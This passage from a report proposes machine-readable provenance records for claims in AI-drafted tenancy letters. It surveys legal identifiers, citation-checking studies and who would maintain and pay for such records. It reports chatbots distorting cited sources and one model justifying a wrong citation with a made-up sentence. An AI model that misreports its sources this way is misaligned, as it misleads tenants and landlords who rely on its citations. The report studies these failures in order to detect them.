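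| Claim | Does the legal source exist? | Does the current law support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The landlord never protected the deposit | The claim cites none | This is a question of fact |
| (b) The limit was 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| (c) The court can award one to three times the deposit | Yes | Mostly, but the court must make an award |
| (d) *Penhallow* requires the maximum | No | No, section 214 sets a range |
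| (e) The landlord cannot serve a section 21 notice until the tenant has the deposit back | Yes | No, private landlords can no longer serve one at all |

Claim (e) passes the existence check because section 21 is a real section and the change for social housing is not due until 2027. To catch the mistake, a checker would need to know the law in force on 12 October 2026 and that this landlord is private. A citator that covers only judgments would not help, because the claim rests on a statute.

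A checker can also flag a correct claim if it reads the wrong version of a statute. For example, it would flag claim (b) if it used the *Housing Act 2004* as originally enacted, which had a 14-day limit.

The landlord's reply could be harder to check than the tenant's letter. Suppose the landlord protects the deposit late and cites *Tiensia*, the 2010 Court of Appeal decision that accepted late protection as a defence. The case exists, its name and reference match, and the landlord can accurately quote the paragraph where the court decided the point. The citation would pass all six steps, even though Parliament has since reversed the result.

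## Attaching sources to individual claims

A citation to *Tiensia* can mislead because it doesn't show when anyone last checked the law. A claim record could show this. It is a machine-readable entry for a single claim that lists its source, the version relied on, and who checked it and when.

Drafting software could create these records while it still has the sources open. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI text, recommends more generally that, where provenance matters, people keep evidence during the writing instead of trying to reconstruct the history from the finished text. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) applies a similar idea to financial work and general question answering. Its system gives each claim a status, linked evidence and an owner, so that a company can later see why someone accepted the claim.

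### What the record contains

No single standard covers a record for a housing letter, but existing ones supply most of the parts.

| Field | What it holds | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact words in the letter | Web Annotation |
| Source | An identifier for the statute, judgment or document | Neutral citation or ECLI for cases, ELI for statutes |
| Version | The date of the law the claim relies on | Point-in-time legislation |
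| Passage | The words in the source that support the claim | Web Annotation, Akoma Ntoso |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the passage | SHA-256 |
| Relation | Whether the claim quotes, paraphrases or applies the source | PROV, in part |
| Checker and result | Who or what checked the claim, and what they found | PROV |
| Check date | When they checked it | PROV |
| Signature | Proof that nobody has changed the record since | Verifiable Credentials |

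The relation field determines how much checking a claim needs. A program can check a quotation against its source, but a person has to check a paraphrase. A claim that applies a source to a dispute needs a reader who also knows the facts of the dispute.

The best identifier for a case in England is its neutral citation, which consists of a year, a court and a number, as ICLR's *Neutral Citation* explains. *Tiensia*, for example, is [2010] EWCA Civ 1224. According to Inner Temple Library, neutral citations began in 2001 and identify the judgment itself, not a published report of it. Older cases have no official neutral citations. The European Case Law Identifier (ECLI) does a similar job across borders. It was meant to solve the problem of each database giving the same ruling a different number, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *European Case Law Identifier (ECLI)*. UK courts have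 not adopted it, according to ICLR's *ECLI number*.

Statutes are easier to identify precisely. Legislation.gov.uk gives every provision its own address, down to the subsection. *URIs*, the site's technical guide, explains the pattern. Section 213(3) of the Housing Act 2004 is "ukpga/2004/34/section/213/3", because the Act is chapter 34 of the public general Acts of 2004. Adding a date to a statute's address brings up the text in force on that day, as far back as February 1991. The site also supplies its texts in Akoma Ntoso, a format that labels each section and subsection so that software can find it. The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) is a common scheme for such addresses, and EUR-Lex's *United Kingdom* page lists the UK as having implemented the first two of the ELI's three parts.

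If software builds a record from one of these addresses but leaves out the date, it gets the latest text available, which may not include recent changes. If it requests a section for a date before that section existed, the site still returns the text, with a note that it was not in force. A program that copied the text without checking the note would record the wrong law.

The *Web Annotation Data Model*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can attach one piece of text to another. It can store an exact quotation with a few words from before and after it, which helps software find the passage again if the page layout changes. The reference page *oa:#TextQuoteSelector leaf node* requires software to convert the text to a standard form first. Section 213 shows why. In a PDF of the 2012 version, the marker for amendment note F1 stands directly before the number 30, so copied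 text can read "F130 days". The hash of that text would not match that of the clean text, and a hurried reader might think the landlord had 130 days.

PROV, another W3C standard, describes where a piece of information came from, who was responsible for it and when. It has terms for quotation and derivation, but none for applying a rule to a dispute. The *PAV ontology* (2013), a related vocabulary, distinguishes the author of a claim from the creator of its record. In the example letter, the tenant makes the claims and the chatbot's software would create the records.

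### A precedent from science

Scientists already have a similar format, the nanopublication. According to *Nanopublications* (2018), each one records an assertion, where the assertion came from, and who created the entry and when. In the paper's example, a reader can trace an assertion to a study published in 1985.

*Publishing without Publishers* (2014) argues that the assertion can be informal text instead of computer code, so a record could keep the tenant's own sentence. Nanopublications can have identifiers computed from their content, as *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes, so a changed entry gets a new identifier. *A Unified Nanopublication Model for Effective and User-Friendly Access* (2020) adds links that mark one entry as a response to another or as an update of it. A landlord who denied claim (a) could attach a response to the tenant's record,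 and both sides could see which point they disputed.

The comparison with science is limited because researchers mostly want their findings to be traceable, whereas the parties to a housing dispute may have a reason to hide or invent evidence. Signatures are therefore more important for letters. Signing was still an experimental extra in the official software library when *nanopub-java* (Kuhn, 2015) presented it.

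### Records for three claims

Suppose that the chatbot's software had created records for the example letter on 12 October 2026, and that a housing adviser had checked them before the tenant sent it. The record for claim (b) would look like this:

| Field | Entry for claim (b) |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Section 213 of the Housing Act 2004 required the landlord to protect it within 30 days" |
| Source | ukpga/2004/34/section/213/3 |
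| Version | 3 March 2025 |
| Passage | "30 days beginning with the date on which it is received" |
| Hash | The 64-character SHA-256 value of the passage |
| Relation | Paraphrases |
| Checker and result | Program: the passage is in the source. Adviser: the passage supports the claim |
| Check date | 12 October 2026 |
| Signature | The adviser's |

The version date is the day the landlord received the deposit, because the duty to protect it began then. Claim (e) concerns what the landlord can do now, so its version date should be the date of the letter. A single "correct as of" date for the whole letter would therefore be wrong for one of these claims.

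The hash adds little here because the record already contains the passage. It would be more useful for a long or private document, such as a bank statement, that the tenant might want to identify without copying into the record.

The other two records would show problems:

| Field | Entry for claim (d) | Entry for claim (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | *Penhallow* "obliges the court to award the maximum" | "The landlord cannot serve a section 21 notice until the tenant has the deposit back" |
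| Source | *Penhallow v Marsh Lettings Ltd*, High Court, with no neutral citation | Garton's guide to tenancy deposits |
| Version | 2021 | 2022 |
| Passage | None | "will only be able to serve a notice pursuant to section 21" |
| Hash | None | The SHA-256 value of the passage |
| Relation | Applies | Paraphrases |
| Checker and result | Program: no case with this name in the databases searched | Program: the passage is in the source. Adviser: private landlords have been unable to serve these notices since 1 May 2026 |
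| Check date | 12 October 2026 | 12 October 2026 |
| Signature | The software provider's | The adviser's |

The entry for (d) records a failed search and no passage. It does not mark the case as invented, because searches sometimes miss real decisions. But the software could leave a judgment out of the letter until it had found the text, which would have kept *Penhallow* from reaching the landlord.

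*A Practical Guide to Tenancy Deposits in Assured Shorthold Tenancies* (Garton, 2022), the source for (e), is real and correctly described the law at the time. A program that only looked for the passage would approve the claim, so software should require a statute or judgment for every claim of law and treat books and web pages as supplementary. The software would then have to look up the law in force on 12 October 2026.

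*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes signed chains of references that trace a claim to its primary sources. Software could use them to detect when a web page about section 21 relied only on other AI-written pages.

Even the right version date may not settle a claim like (e). According to Chorley Council's *Renters' Rights Act 2025* page, a valid section 21 notice from before 1 May 2026 can remain in effect until possession proceedings are complete. For a tenant already in court, the date of the notice would matter too.

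### What a program can check

The claims in a housing letter vary widely in how easily anyone could check them.

| What the record has to show | Example | Who can check it | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | *Penhallow* in (d) | A program with a good database | High |
| The quotation is exact | The passage in the record for (b) | A program | High |
| The law was in force on a date | Section 21 in (e) | A program for the text, a person for the exceptions | Fairly high |
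| The source supports the claim | "Allows" in (c) | A person, with help from a model | Moderate |
| A fact of the tenancy is true | The unprotected deposit in (a) | Whoever issued the document, or a court | Depends on the fact |
| The case will end a certain way | "The court will award £3,600" | Nobody in advance | Low |

Checking that a source exists mostly means comparing text. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a program settled 94.1% of the fields in academic references by exact or nearly exact matching, without using a language model. Results should be similar for legal references where the database is complete.

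Exact matching is almost too strict for checking quotations. Liu and colleagues list small misquotations by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs in their collection. One brief had "vesting authority" for "vesting of authority", which is harmless. Another had "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping". An exact-matching program would flag both, so it should show the difference and let the reader decide whether it matters.

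Numbers need more care because the same value can appear in a source with a different meaning. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested ways to trace the figures in papers written by AI research agents. A check that only looked for the same value somewhere in the source material accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that had the wrong source or none. Adding a comparison of the surrounding context raised the share of accepted claims that were traceable from 77% to 92%, but the stricter check found only 60% of the traceable claims. A tenant's bank statement has the same problem, since a payment of £1,200 could be a deposit or a month's rent.

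Official texts can lag behind the law, so a careful record would also give the date through which the source was current. For section 215B of the *Housing Act 2004*, that date is 26 August 2026.

### Whether sources support the sentences that cite them

Chatbots that search the web already attach sources to sentences, so researchers can measure how often the source supports the sentence. In the largest such study, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities. They downloaded the pages the models cited and had GPT-4o-mini compare each page with the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% distorted the source or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

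Another 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that chose suitable sources more often did not always report them more accurately. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misreported its sources 42.3% of the time, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time but misreported only 12.3%. A claim record therefore has to identify the kind of source as well as the passage.

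The researchers could download only 58% of the different pages cited. They call their failure rates conservative because the missing pages were often forums. This argument is convincing for whether sources were suitable, but less convincing for whether they were distorted, since a model can summarise a forum post accurately.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgements of whether cited passages supported AI-written sentences. Human assessors read sentences from 45 AI systems' answers with the first passage cited for each, and labelled the support as full, partial or none. Across 6,742 pairs, the assessors found no support in 35%, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of the pairs.

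On a further 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing, and agreement rose to 72%. Some assessors may simply have followed the model. An adviser who checks claim records might do the same if the software displayed its verdict first.

Another person then judged 537 of the disputed pairs afresh. For pairs from the first group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. These figures are low partly because the sample included only disputed pairs. But some human mistakes were basic, such as missing a statement in the middle of a passage or relying on memory of the topic.

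### Tests on legal text

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A language model had written the claims. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half, and did not contain the information in the remaining quarter. Each model received the full decision and had to sort each claim into one of these three groups.

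The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It had also extracted the sample claims from real briefs and seems to have written the test claims, which may have raised its score. Across all seven models, 4.3% of contradicted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims that the decision did not address, so the models detected contradictions more reliably than missing support.

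One claim described an appeal as concerning "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law section, but many models approved the claim, apparently using outside knowledge of what that section covers. This would be harmless in a letter. Using outside knowledge could be more serious with claim (e), because a model might approve it based on the old law, without support from the current text.

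Demir and Canbaz suggest that using several models together could reduce mistakes, but a simple majority vote may do worse than the best single model. In their results, at least four of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), while the best model was wrong on about 3%.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to a completely different case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

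In about two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. For example, GPT-5 approved a citation for a quotation about judging statements in context, although the cited page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. Its explanation relied on a made-up sentence.

Most of these errors involved a quotation, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A plain text search would have caught these quotations, which is a good reason to include the passage in a claim record and have a program look for it before any model evaluates the citation. Instructions to check the page more strictly also helped, but they caused more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-5 detected 68.8% of wrong pages, up from 55.5%, and flagged 16.9% of good citations, up from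 11.6%.

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 cited sentences and 306 lack support, as in the study by Seo and colleagues. A model that checks these sentences as well as the average model in the New York test would pass 47 of the 306 (15.4%) and 679 of the other 694 (97.8%). By this rough calculation, about 6.5% of the sentences marked "supported" would lack support, compared with 30.6% without the check. The real figure would probably be higher, because the New York models were given the right document and web pages are less orderly than judgments.

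Even people sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim, which limits how much anyone can expect from a machine. All three of Verma's legal analysts gave the same answer for nine of ten citations from opinions and eight of ten from briefs. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. Two annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) agreed more often on a narrower task, picking out the citations relevant to each issue in a judgment. Their choices matched with an F1 score of 97%, while the model scored about 74% against them. The samples are small, but they suggest that competent readers would disagree about perhaps one citation in ten. A record should therefore name the person who judged that a source supports a claim.

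### Facts of the tenancy

The best source for a fact such as the deposit in claim (a) is usually a document from a third party. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) describes a signed format for such documents. An issuer signs a credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. In W3C's example, a university issues a degree, the graduate holds it, and an employer checks it. In a housing dispute, the issuer could be a deposit scheme, the holder the landlord or tenant, and the verifier the other party or a court.

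A deposit certificate would suit this format well. If the landlord had protected the £1,200, the scheme could sign a statement of the amount, the address and the date, and the tenant's software could check it in seconds. Proving that nobody protected the deposit is harder, because all three schemes would have to sign a statement that they had searched their past and present records and found nothing. The search could still miss a protected deposit if a name was misspelled, so it should also use the property's unique reference number.

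The tenant could prove the payment with a signed bank record. Van der Hiel, who announced version 2.0 of the credentials standard for W3C, notes that holders can show a verifier only part of a credential, so the tenant could disclose the £1,200 payment without revealing the rest of the month's spending.

A gas safety record comes from a third party, the engineer who did the check. If the engineer signed it digitally, the tenant could confirm that the landlord had not changed the date. The signature would not prove that the engineer tested the boiler properly.

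England's new landlord database will hold copies of some of these documents. It opens on 15 December 2026, and Property Reporter's *Government sets launch date for mandatory rental property register* (2026) confirms that every private landlord will have to register. The National Residential Landlords Association's guide, *Register Your Rental Property Service*, gives the first deadline as 14 March 2027, for the West Midlands, and the last as 14 November 2027, for the South West. Landlords must enter the rent, the number of occupants, the latest gas and electrical safety records and the energy certificate. On its *Renters' Rights Act* page, mydeposits says it expects the database to link each home to its unique reference number.

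The database would not help with claim (a), because the NRLA's list of required information does not include deposit protection. It would be more useful for a claim that the landlord had no gas safety record, but the government has not said when tenants will be able to search it. Each entry is also the landlord's own statement, though it is better evidence than a remark in a letter because councils will be able to fine landlords up to £40,000 for knowingly or recklessly giving false information.

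*The Assured Tenancies (Private Rented Sector)* (2026) regulations list what a landlord's written statement of tenancy terms must contain, so such a statement could support a claim about what the landlord agreed to.

Many facts rest on testimony alone. A tenant might write that the damp appeared in January or that the landlord promised on the phone to repair the boiler. The record can cite a dated photograph or a note of the call, and a hash can show that the file has not changed since. But if the only source is the tenant's memory, the record should give "tenant's own account" as the source and leave the checker field empty. The landlord would then know that the claim needs evidence because a search can't settle it.

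Sources give even less support to a prediction. The tenant can cite section 214 for the range, and perhaps a few earlier awards, but the court chooses the figure, so software should never mark "the court will award £3,600" as supported.

### Objections to claim records

A real source can be misapplied, as *Qdime* was in *Victoria Place*. The freeholder's representative could have produced a record with the right reference and date and an accurate quotation, and *Qdime* would still not have helped. Claim records cannot prevent this mistake, but they can make it easier to find, since the freeholder would have had to choose "applies" and point to a passage. Someone without legal training would probably still need help to see why the passage did not fit.

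Another objection is that splitting a letter into separate claims loses the connections that make it an argument. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a rule that assertions in nanopublications should be atomic, independent, declarative and absolute. Legal claims often don't meet this rule. Claim (c) matters only if (a) is true, and the answer to (e) is different for a social landlord. An extra field for conditions and links to other claims could address part of this objection, and the reader would still have the full letter. But the record could not show what the letter leaves out. If the landlord had already repaid the deposit, the records for (b) and (c) could be correct while the letter as a whole was misleading.

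The objection about false authority is more serious. Seo and colleagues note that people rarely open the pages a chatbot cites, and a row of green ticks could make them even less likely to do so. A signature may add to the effect, although *Who Wrote This?* points out that a valid one does not show that the recorded history is true or complete. Similarly, under W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), a verifier who has confirmed that a credential is authentic must still decide whether to rely on its contents.

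The display could reduce this danger by stating exactly what each checker did. For example, "Program found these words in section 213" is less misleading than a tick. Someone could still sign without reading anything, as people can with court certificates, but the landlord could compare the passage with the claim in a minute or two, without having to trust the signer.

A record might also name a source that played no part in the drafting. For example, a chatbot could write claim (b) from its training and look up section 213 afterwards. *ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes between the documents an AI system cites and those that influenced its answer. The distinction matters to a researcher studying why a model makes mistakes, but makes little difference to the landlord, who needs to know whether section 213 supports the claim.

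A tenant who pastes the letter into an email or web form would lose any record stored in the file, just as with a Content Credential. The simplest fix is to print the most important fields in the letter itself. After claim (b), for example, the software could add "Housing Act 2004, s 213(3), as in force on 3 March 2025; checked 12 October 2026". That is 16 words, so five such notes would make the 260-word letter about 30% longer. The notes would survive copying, printing and scanning. The hash and the signature would not, but the landlord could look up the section without them. A short reference number could link to the full record if someone kept a copy online.

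## Who would maintain a record of sources

A reference number printed on the tenant's letter is useful only while somebody keeps the full record it refers to. In England, money claims under a statute generally have a six-year time limit, so a dispute over a deposit paid in March 2025 could still reach a court in early 2031. By then the adviser who checked the letter may have changed jobs, the provider may have retired the chatbot, and Parliament may have amended the deposit rules again.

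Keeping the records usable would involve six tasks:

| Task | Why the example letter needs it | Who does similar work today |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers | The address for section 213(3) must still lead to that provision in 2031 | Courts and official publishers |
| Complete and current law | A failed search for *Penhallow* means little if many judgments are missing | Official publishers, non-profits, commercial databases |
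| Notice of repeal or reversal | The adviser has to learn that section 21 notices have ended | Official editors for statutes, commercial citators for cases |
| Signing keys and their revocation | The landlord must be able to tell the adviser's signature from a thief's | The bodies that issue certificates |
| Correction of errors | Somebody has to fix a record with the wrong date or passage | Courts and publishers, for their own texts |
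| Free access for both sides | The landlord must be able to open the source the tenant relied on | Official sites, non-profits, advice charities |

None of these organisations does the work for individual claims in private letters.

### Statutes and official guidance

The National Archives, a government department, runs legislation.gov.uk and is the official publisher for the UK Government. *Official place of publication for newly enacted legislation* explains that new Acts appear on the site under the authority of the King's Printer. According to The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), its staff applied 158,539 amendments to the site's texts in the year to March 2026. Parliament votes most of the department's money, and the rest comes from fees, commercial income and grants. The department's net running costs were £52.4 million, but that total also covers exhibitions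 and military records, so it doesn't show what maintaining the statutes costs.

Even at that rate, the editors can fall behind. They list outstanding changes beside the provision concerned, according to the standard notice on pages such as *Enterprise Act 2002, Schedule 26* (2002). Software that created a claim record would need to read this list as well as the text.

Nobody alerts tenants when a section of the law changes. The National Archives has won a £250,000 grant for a tracking service, but the service is for businesses that need to know where UK and EU law have diverged. A similar service for housing law could have warned advisers about section 21 well before May 2026.

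Official guidance goes out of date too, and chatbots pick it up. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Department for Business and Trade, 2026) describes how staff dealt with about 150 outdated pages out of 700,000. They redirected the old addresses instead of adding "withdrawn" banners, because people in user research had skipped over such banners and because staff wanted to keep the pages away from chatbots. This makes claims like (e) less likely in future, but if a claim record cites one of those pages, its link now leads somewhere else, so whoever keeps the record would also need an archived copy of the page.

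### Judgments in England and Wales

Find Case Law is the closest thing to a public source for judgments. The National Archives provides the service jointly with the Ministry of Justice, the courts service and the Judicial Office, and its *About Find Case Law* describes the service as still in beta.

Courts choose which judgments to send to the National Archives. Its *Courts and coverage* lists regular deliveries from the High Court and the courts above it, but not from the county court, where tenants bring deposit claims. Most awards under section 214 therefore never appear there, and tenants can't find a representative set showing what judges usually order.

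Find Case Law's coverage also affects the search for *Penhallow*. Courts have sent judgments directly to the database only since 19 April 2022. Earlier ones came from various sources, including BAILII, a free database of British and Irish law. Failing to find a High Court judgment from 2021 is therefore slightly weaker evidence that it was invented than failing to find one from 2023. Find Case Law may also hold a judgment without the appeal that overturned it.

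The National Archives' *Find Case Law* guide for developers describes a feed that would be very useful to a record-keeper. It lists every judgment that changes, with a hash of its text. Software that had stored the old hash could tell whether the text had been revised or an editor had only added links, and could prompt the adviser to reread the passage if the text had changed. This would not have helped with *Tiensia*, because Parliament reversed the effect of that decision without changing the text of the judgment, so the hash would have stayed the same.

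The service's terms of use make it risky to rely on for anyone who promises to keep records for years. The National Archives supplies judgments "as is" under its *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, accepts no liability for errors and does not guarantee continued supply. Users must take down any judgment that a court has replaced with a revised version, so a record-keeper who published complete old copies to show exactly what the tenant had relied on could break this rule. Quoting a short passage is less likely to be a problem because the licence preserves existing copyright exceptions.

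Looking up one case at a time needs no special permission. According to The National Archives' *When you need permission*, searching the collection in bulk by program requires permission, which is free to apply for. A company building a free citator from these judgments, to warn people about cases like *Tiensia*, would therefore have to apply.

Plans to improve the service have also run into difficulty. The National Archives' *Find Case Law Public Beta Development* (2025) invited bids for a development contract of up to three years, worth up to £3.45 million. The department published an award notice in March 2026 and a notice terminating the procurement in April.

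### Tribunal decisions that people cannot find

Tribunal decisions matter more than High Court judgments in many housing disputes, and they are harder to find. Someone checking a decision of the First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) may need to know how old it is before choosing a website. *Where can I find past First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber)*, from the Leasehold Advisory Service (LEASE), sends readers to one site for recent decisions and to LEASE's own database for historic ones. The housing secretary appoints LEASE's board. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Decisions of the Residental Property Division* points to a collection that starts in December 2018.

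Many descriptions in the GOV.UK list *Residential property tribunal decisions* give the region, the panel members and a date, but not the legal point. The National Archives is moving tribunal decisions from GOV.UK to Find Case Law. If it also moves the Property Chamber's decisions, readers could search them alongside those of the higher courts.

In the Your Home Partners case, the Scottish tribunal could not find one of its own decisions. Skilling's commentary for the Law Society of Scotland explains how this could happen. The tribunal's website lets users filter decisions by procedural rule or by the parties' names, but not by reference number. Filtering by the relevant rule still leaves 441 pages of results, and users can move through them only five pages at a time from either end, so reaching the middle takes about 44 jumps.

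Skilling argues that the landlords had no way to check the references, and that this conflicts with the tribunal's duty to help people without lawyers take part. That is fair for the two tribunal decisions they cited, but it doesn't excuse the invented Act, which they could have looked up on legislation.gov.uk in a minute. A search box for reference numbers would be easy to add, and claim records for Scottish tribunal decisions would be of little use without one.

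### Page numbers and prices in the United States

American courts have a different problem. For most state court systems and all federal courts below the Supreme Court, the official source of the final text and page numbers is a series of books from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. *Archive for the 'Official' Category*, from the legal citation blog Citing Legally, explains that a competitor must license the data or buy the books and extract it. This is why the AI agents in the Princeton tests found so few wrong pincites.

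Price is another barrier. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' own records system charges by the page, and that commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a single query. They make three proposals:

- Courts should teach people without lawyers about the risks of AI and how to check a citation.
- The public should have free access to all case law.
- Courts and lay people should have automated tools that check citations.

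Liu and colleagues' model for free access is CanLII, a non-profit database that the Federation of Law Societies of Canada maintains. It covers every Canadian court and is generally complete for cases since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore tell a party that checking a citation took only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that no US court could reasonably assume that checking is this easy. They also warn that if responsible AI use comes to require a subscription to a legal database, some people may find hiring a lawyer cheaper and less risky than representing themselves.

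Free access would help with non-existent cases and wrong pages, but it would do less about real cases that people misapply, such as *Qdime*.

### Correcting mistakes

Even authoritative texts contain errors, and publishers correct them in different ways. In April 2016 Thomson Reuters told subscribers that its software had dropped words from US decisions published since November 2014. *The Thomson Reuters Errata Notice*, from Citing Legally, records that the list of affected cases grew from about 600 to more than 2,500 within a week, and that the company later linked to corrected versions with the missing words highlighted. A lawyer who quoted a faulty copy exactly could still have misquoted the judge.

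US courts sometimes revise their own opinions without telling anyone. Free Law Project's *Detecting Judicial Corrections* (2014) gives the example of a dissent in which Justice Scalia had described the Environmental Protection Agency's position in an earlier case backwards. BAILII, by contrast, alters a judgment only when the court or tribunal authorises it, according to its *Removal or Alteration of Judgments*.

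People may also want a judgment to be harder to find, for example a tenant with an old eviction judgment. CourtListener accepts requests to remove cases from the results of major search engines, and Free Law Project's *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy* describes how its board weighs privacy against public access.

A claim record would need a procedure for corrections. If the adviser discovered in November that the record for (b) had the wrong version date, overwriting it would hide what the landlord saw in October. The adviser should instead add a corrected record linked to the original, and the reference number on the letter should lead to both.

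### Keys, standards and facts

Suppose a thief steals the housing adviser's private key in January 2027 and uses it to sign a false record dated October 2026. Revoking the key would stop people trusting new signatures, but the landlord would still need to know which old ones are genuine. An independent time-stamp can show that the real record existed in October. The record-keeper would have to preserve the time-stamp, the certificate and the date of revocation for as long as the dispute could last, even if the adviser's charity closed.

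Standards bodies supply formats and rules for a record of sources. W3C publishes the formats for annotations and credentials, C2PA has rules for certificates, and OASIS maintains Akoma Ntoso, the format Find Case Law uses, under the name LegalDocML. Their members are mostly companies and institutions that want their products to work together. Someone else would have to handle advisers' reports of stolen keys.

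For claim (a), the three deposit schemes already answer enquiries from tenants, so they would just need to sign each answer and keep a copy. Charities such as Shelter and Citizens Advice already explain the law to tenants for free and would make good checkers, but checking letters would take their advisers' time from other work.

### What happened to ClaimReview

Fact-checkers have maintained a system of this kind, called ClaimReview, for a decade. They add a short piece of code to an article so that software can read the claim being checked, who made it and how they rated it. A small group developed the idea in 2015, and fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles by the summer of 2025, according to Poynter (2025). The code is open and is part of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages. The fact-checkers wrote the records, kept them on their own websites and gave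 them to search engines free of charge.

Most readers saw the results through Google. People in the EU saw fact-checks more than 120 million times in six months of 2024, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*.

On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out the display in Search over the following weeks and months, along with six other features such as vehicle listings. It gave low use as the reason. Page rankings would not change, and other companies could keep using the code. Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, complained that Google had neither consulted nor warned its partners. Google told Poynter that the change was a "minor cleanup" with no effect on traffic to the pages.

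Three months later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked at how its recent work appeared in Google's results. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025) reports that in 10–15% of searches, the text under the link suggested that the charity had reached the opposite conclusion. The survey was small and had no figure from before June, so it can't show that the withdrawal caused the problem. But Full Fact still put ClaimReview code on its fact-checks, so a clear, machine-readable statement of its conclusion was available.

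The records survived. Google kept a separate search tool, Fact Check Explorer, according to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which helped create ClaimReview, offers researchers a free dataset of more than 240,000 checked claims, but it has relied on Google's money for this too. More than 56,000 people had downloaded an app based on the same data, but the lab closed the app at the end of 2024 because it lacked the resources to maintain it.

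The supply of new records is also at risk. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 10 fact-checking projects that started in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped. The main causes seem to be lost grants and Meta's decision to end its US fact-checking programme, not the change in Search.

ClaimReview also shows that an accurate record can do harm if it is attached to the wrong text. In January 2018, Google's software attached a Washington Post fact-check to a Daily Caller article about Robert Mueller's investigation, a link that Poynter (2018) describes as an error. Quoting the exact words of the claim in a claim record reduces this risk, because the landlord can then check whether they match the letter.

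For housing letters, it is safest not to rely on one company to display claim records. The fact-checks survived Google's decision because they used an open format, but readers lost the place where they usually saw them. Notes printed in the tenant's letter would remain even if a mail program stopped displaying claim records.

### Who would pay

Three arrangements are realistic. A public body could run a register, private checkers could compete under a certification scheme, or the AI provider could create the records when its chatbot drafts a letter.

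A public register could hold entries for common claims of law, such as the 30-day limit in (b), and leave the facts of each letter in a private record that only the two sides can open. A public register of every letter would be a bad idea, because letters mention arrears, illness and family disputes.

Checking common claims for a shared register would also be far cheaper than checking every letter. Suppose tenants and landlords sent 100,000 letters a year and an adviser spent 20 minutes on each. That would take about 33,000 hours, or 20 full-time staff at 1,650 hours each. If the register held 500 common claims and an expert spent half an hour on each every three months, the work would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. These numbers are illustrative, and somebody would still have to decide whether an entry fitted a particular tenancy. Taxpayers could fund the register,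 or the government could add its cost to the fees landlords pay.

Certified checkers would charge the person who requested the check, unless a charity or legal aid paid. An AI provider would recover its costs from subscriptions or other income. The extra cost per letter could be small, because the software already has the sources open.

### Who would be liable for a wrong record

Suppose the record for claim (e) wrongly confirmed the old rule, and the tenant ignored a valid notice as a result.

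If a public register used terms like those of Find Case Law, the tenant would get no compensation from it. Parliament could choose otherwise, as it did for land registration. The Land Registration Act 2002 entitles people to compensation for losses from certain mistakes, and HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 22.7 million requests for "official guaranteed" information services in a year. Guaranteeing who owns a house is easier than guaranteeing how the law applies to a tenancy, so a similar guarantee for claim records should probably cover only the text and its dates.

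A certified checker would owe the paying customer reasonable care, and the certification scheme could require insurance. The landlord would have less protection, since English courts rarely hold one side's adviser liable to the other.

The position of AI providers is less settled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the statement concludes that a business can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, and that developers of general-purpose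 models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

Invented cases are now foreseeable, so a provider could not be sure of that protection. Much would depend on the record's wording. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, commenting on the draft, explains that a claim for negligent misrepresentation would probably depend on whether someone had taken responsibility for the information and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. A record that reads "checked and correct" encourages much more reliance than one that reads "these words appear in section 213". Providers would therefore have a good legal reason to use the narrower wording.

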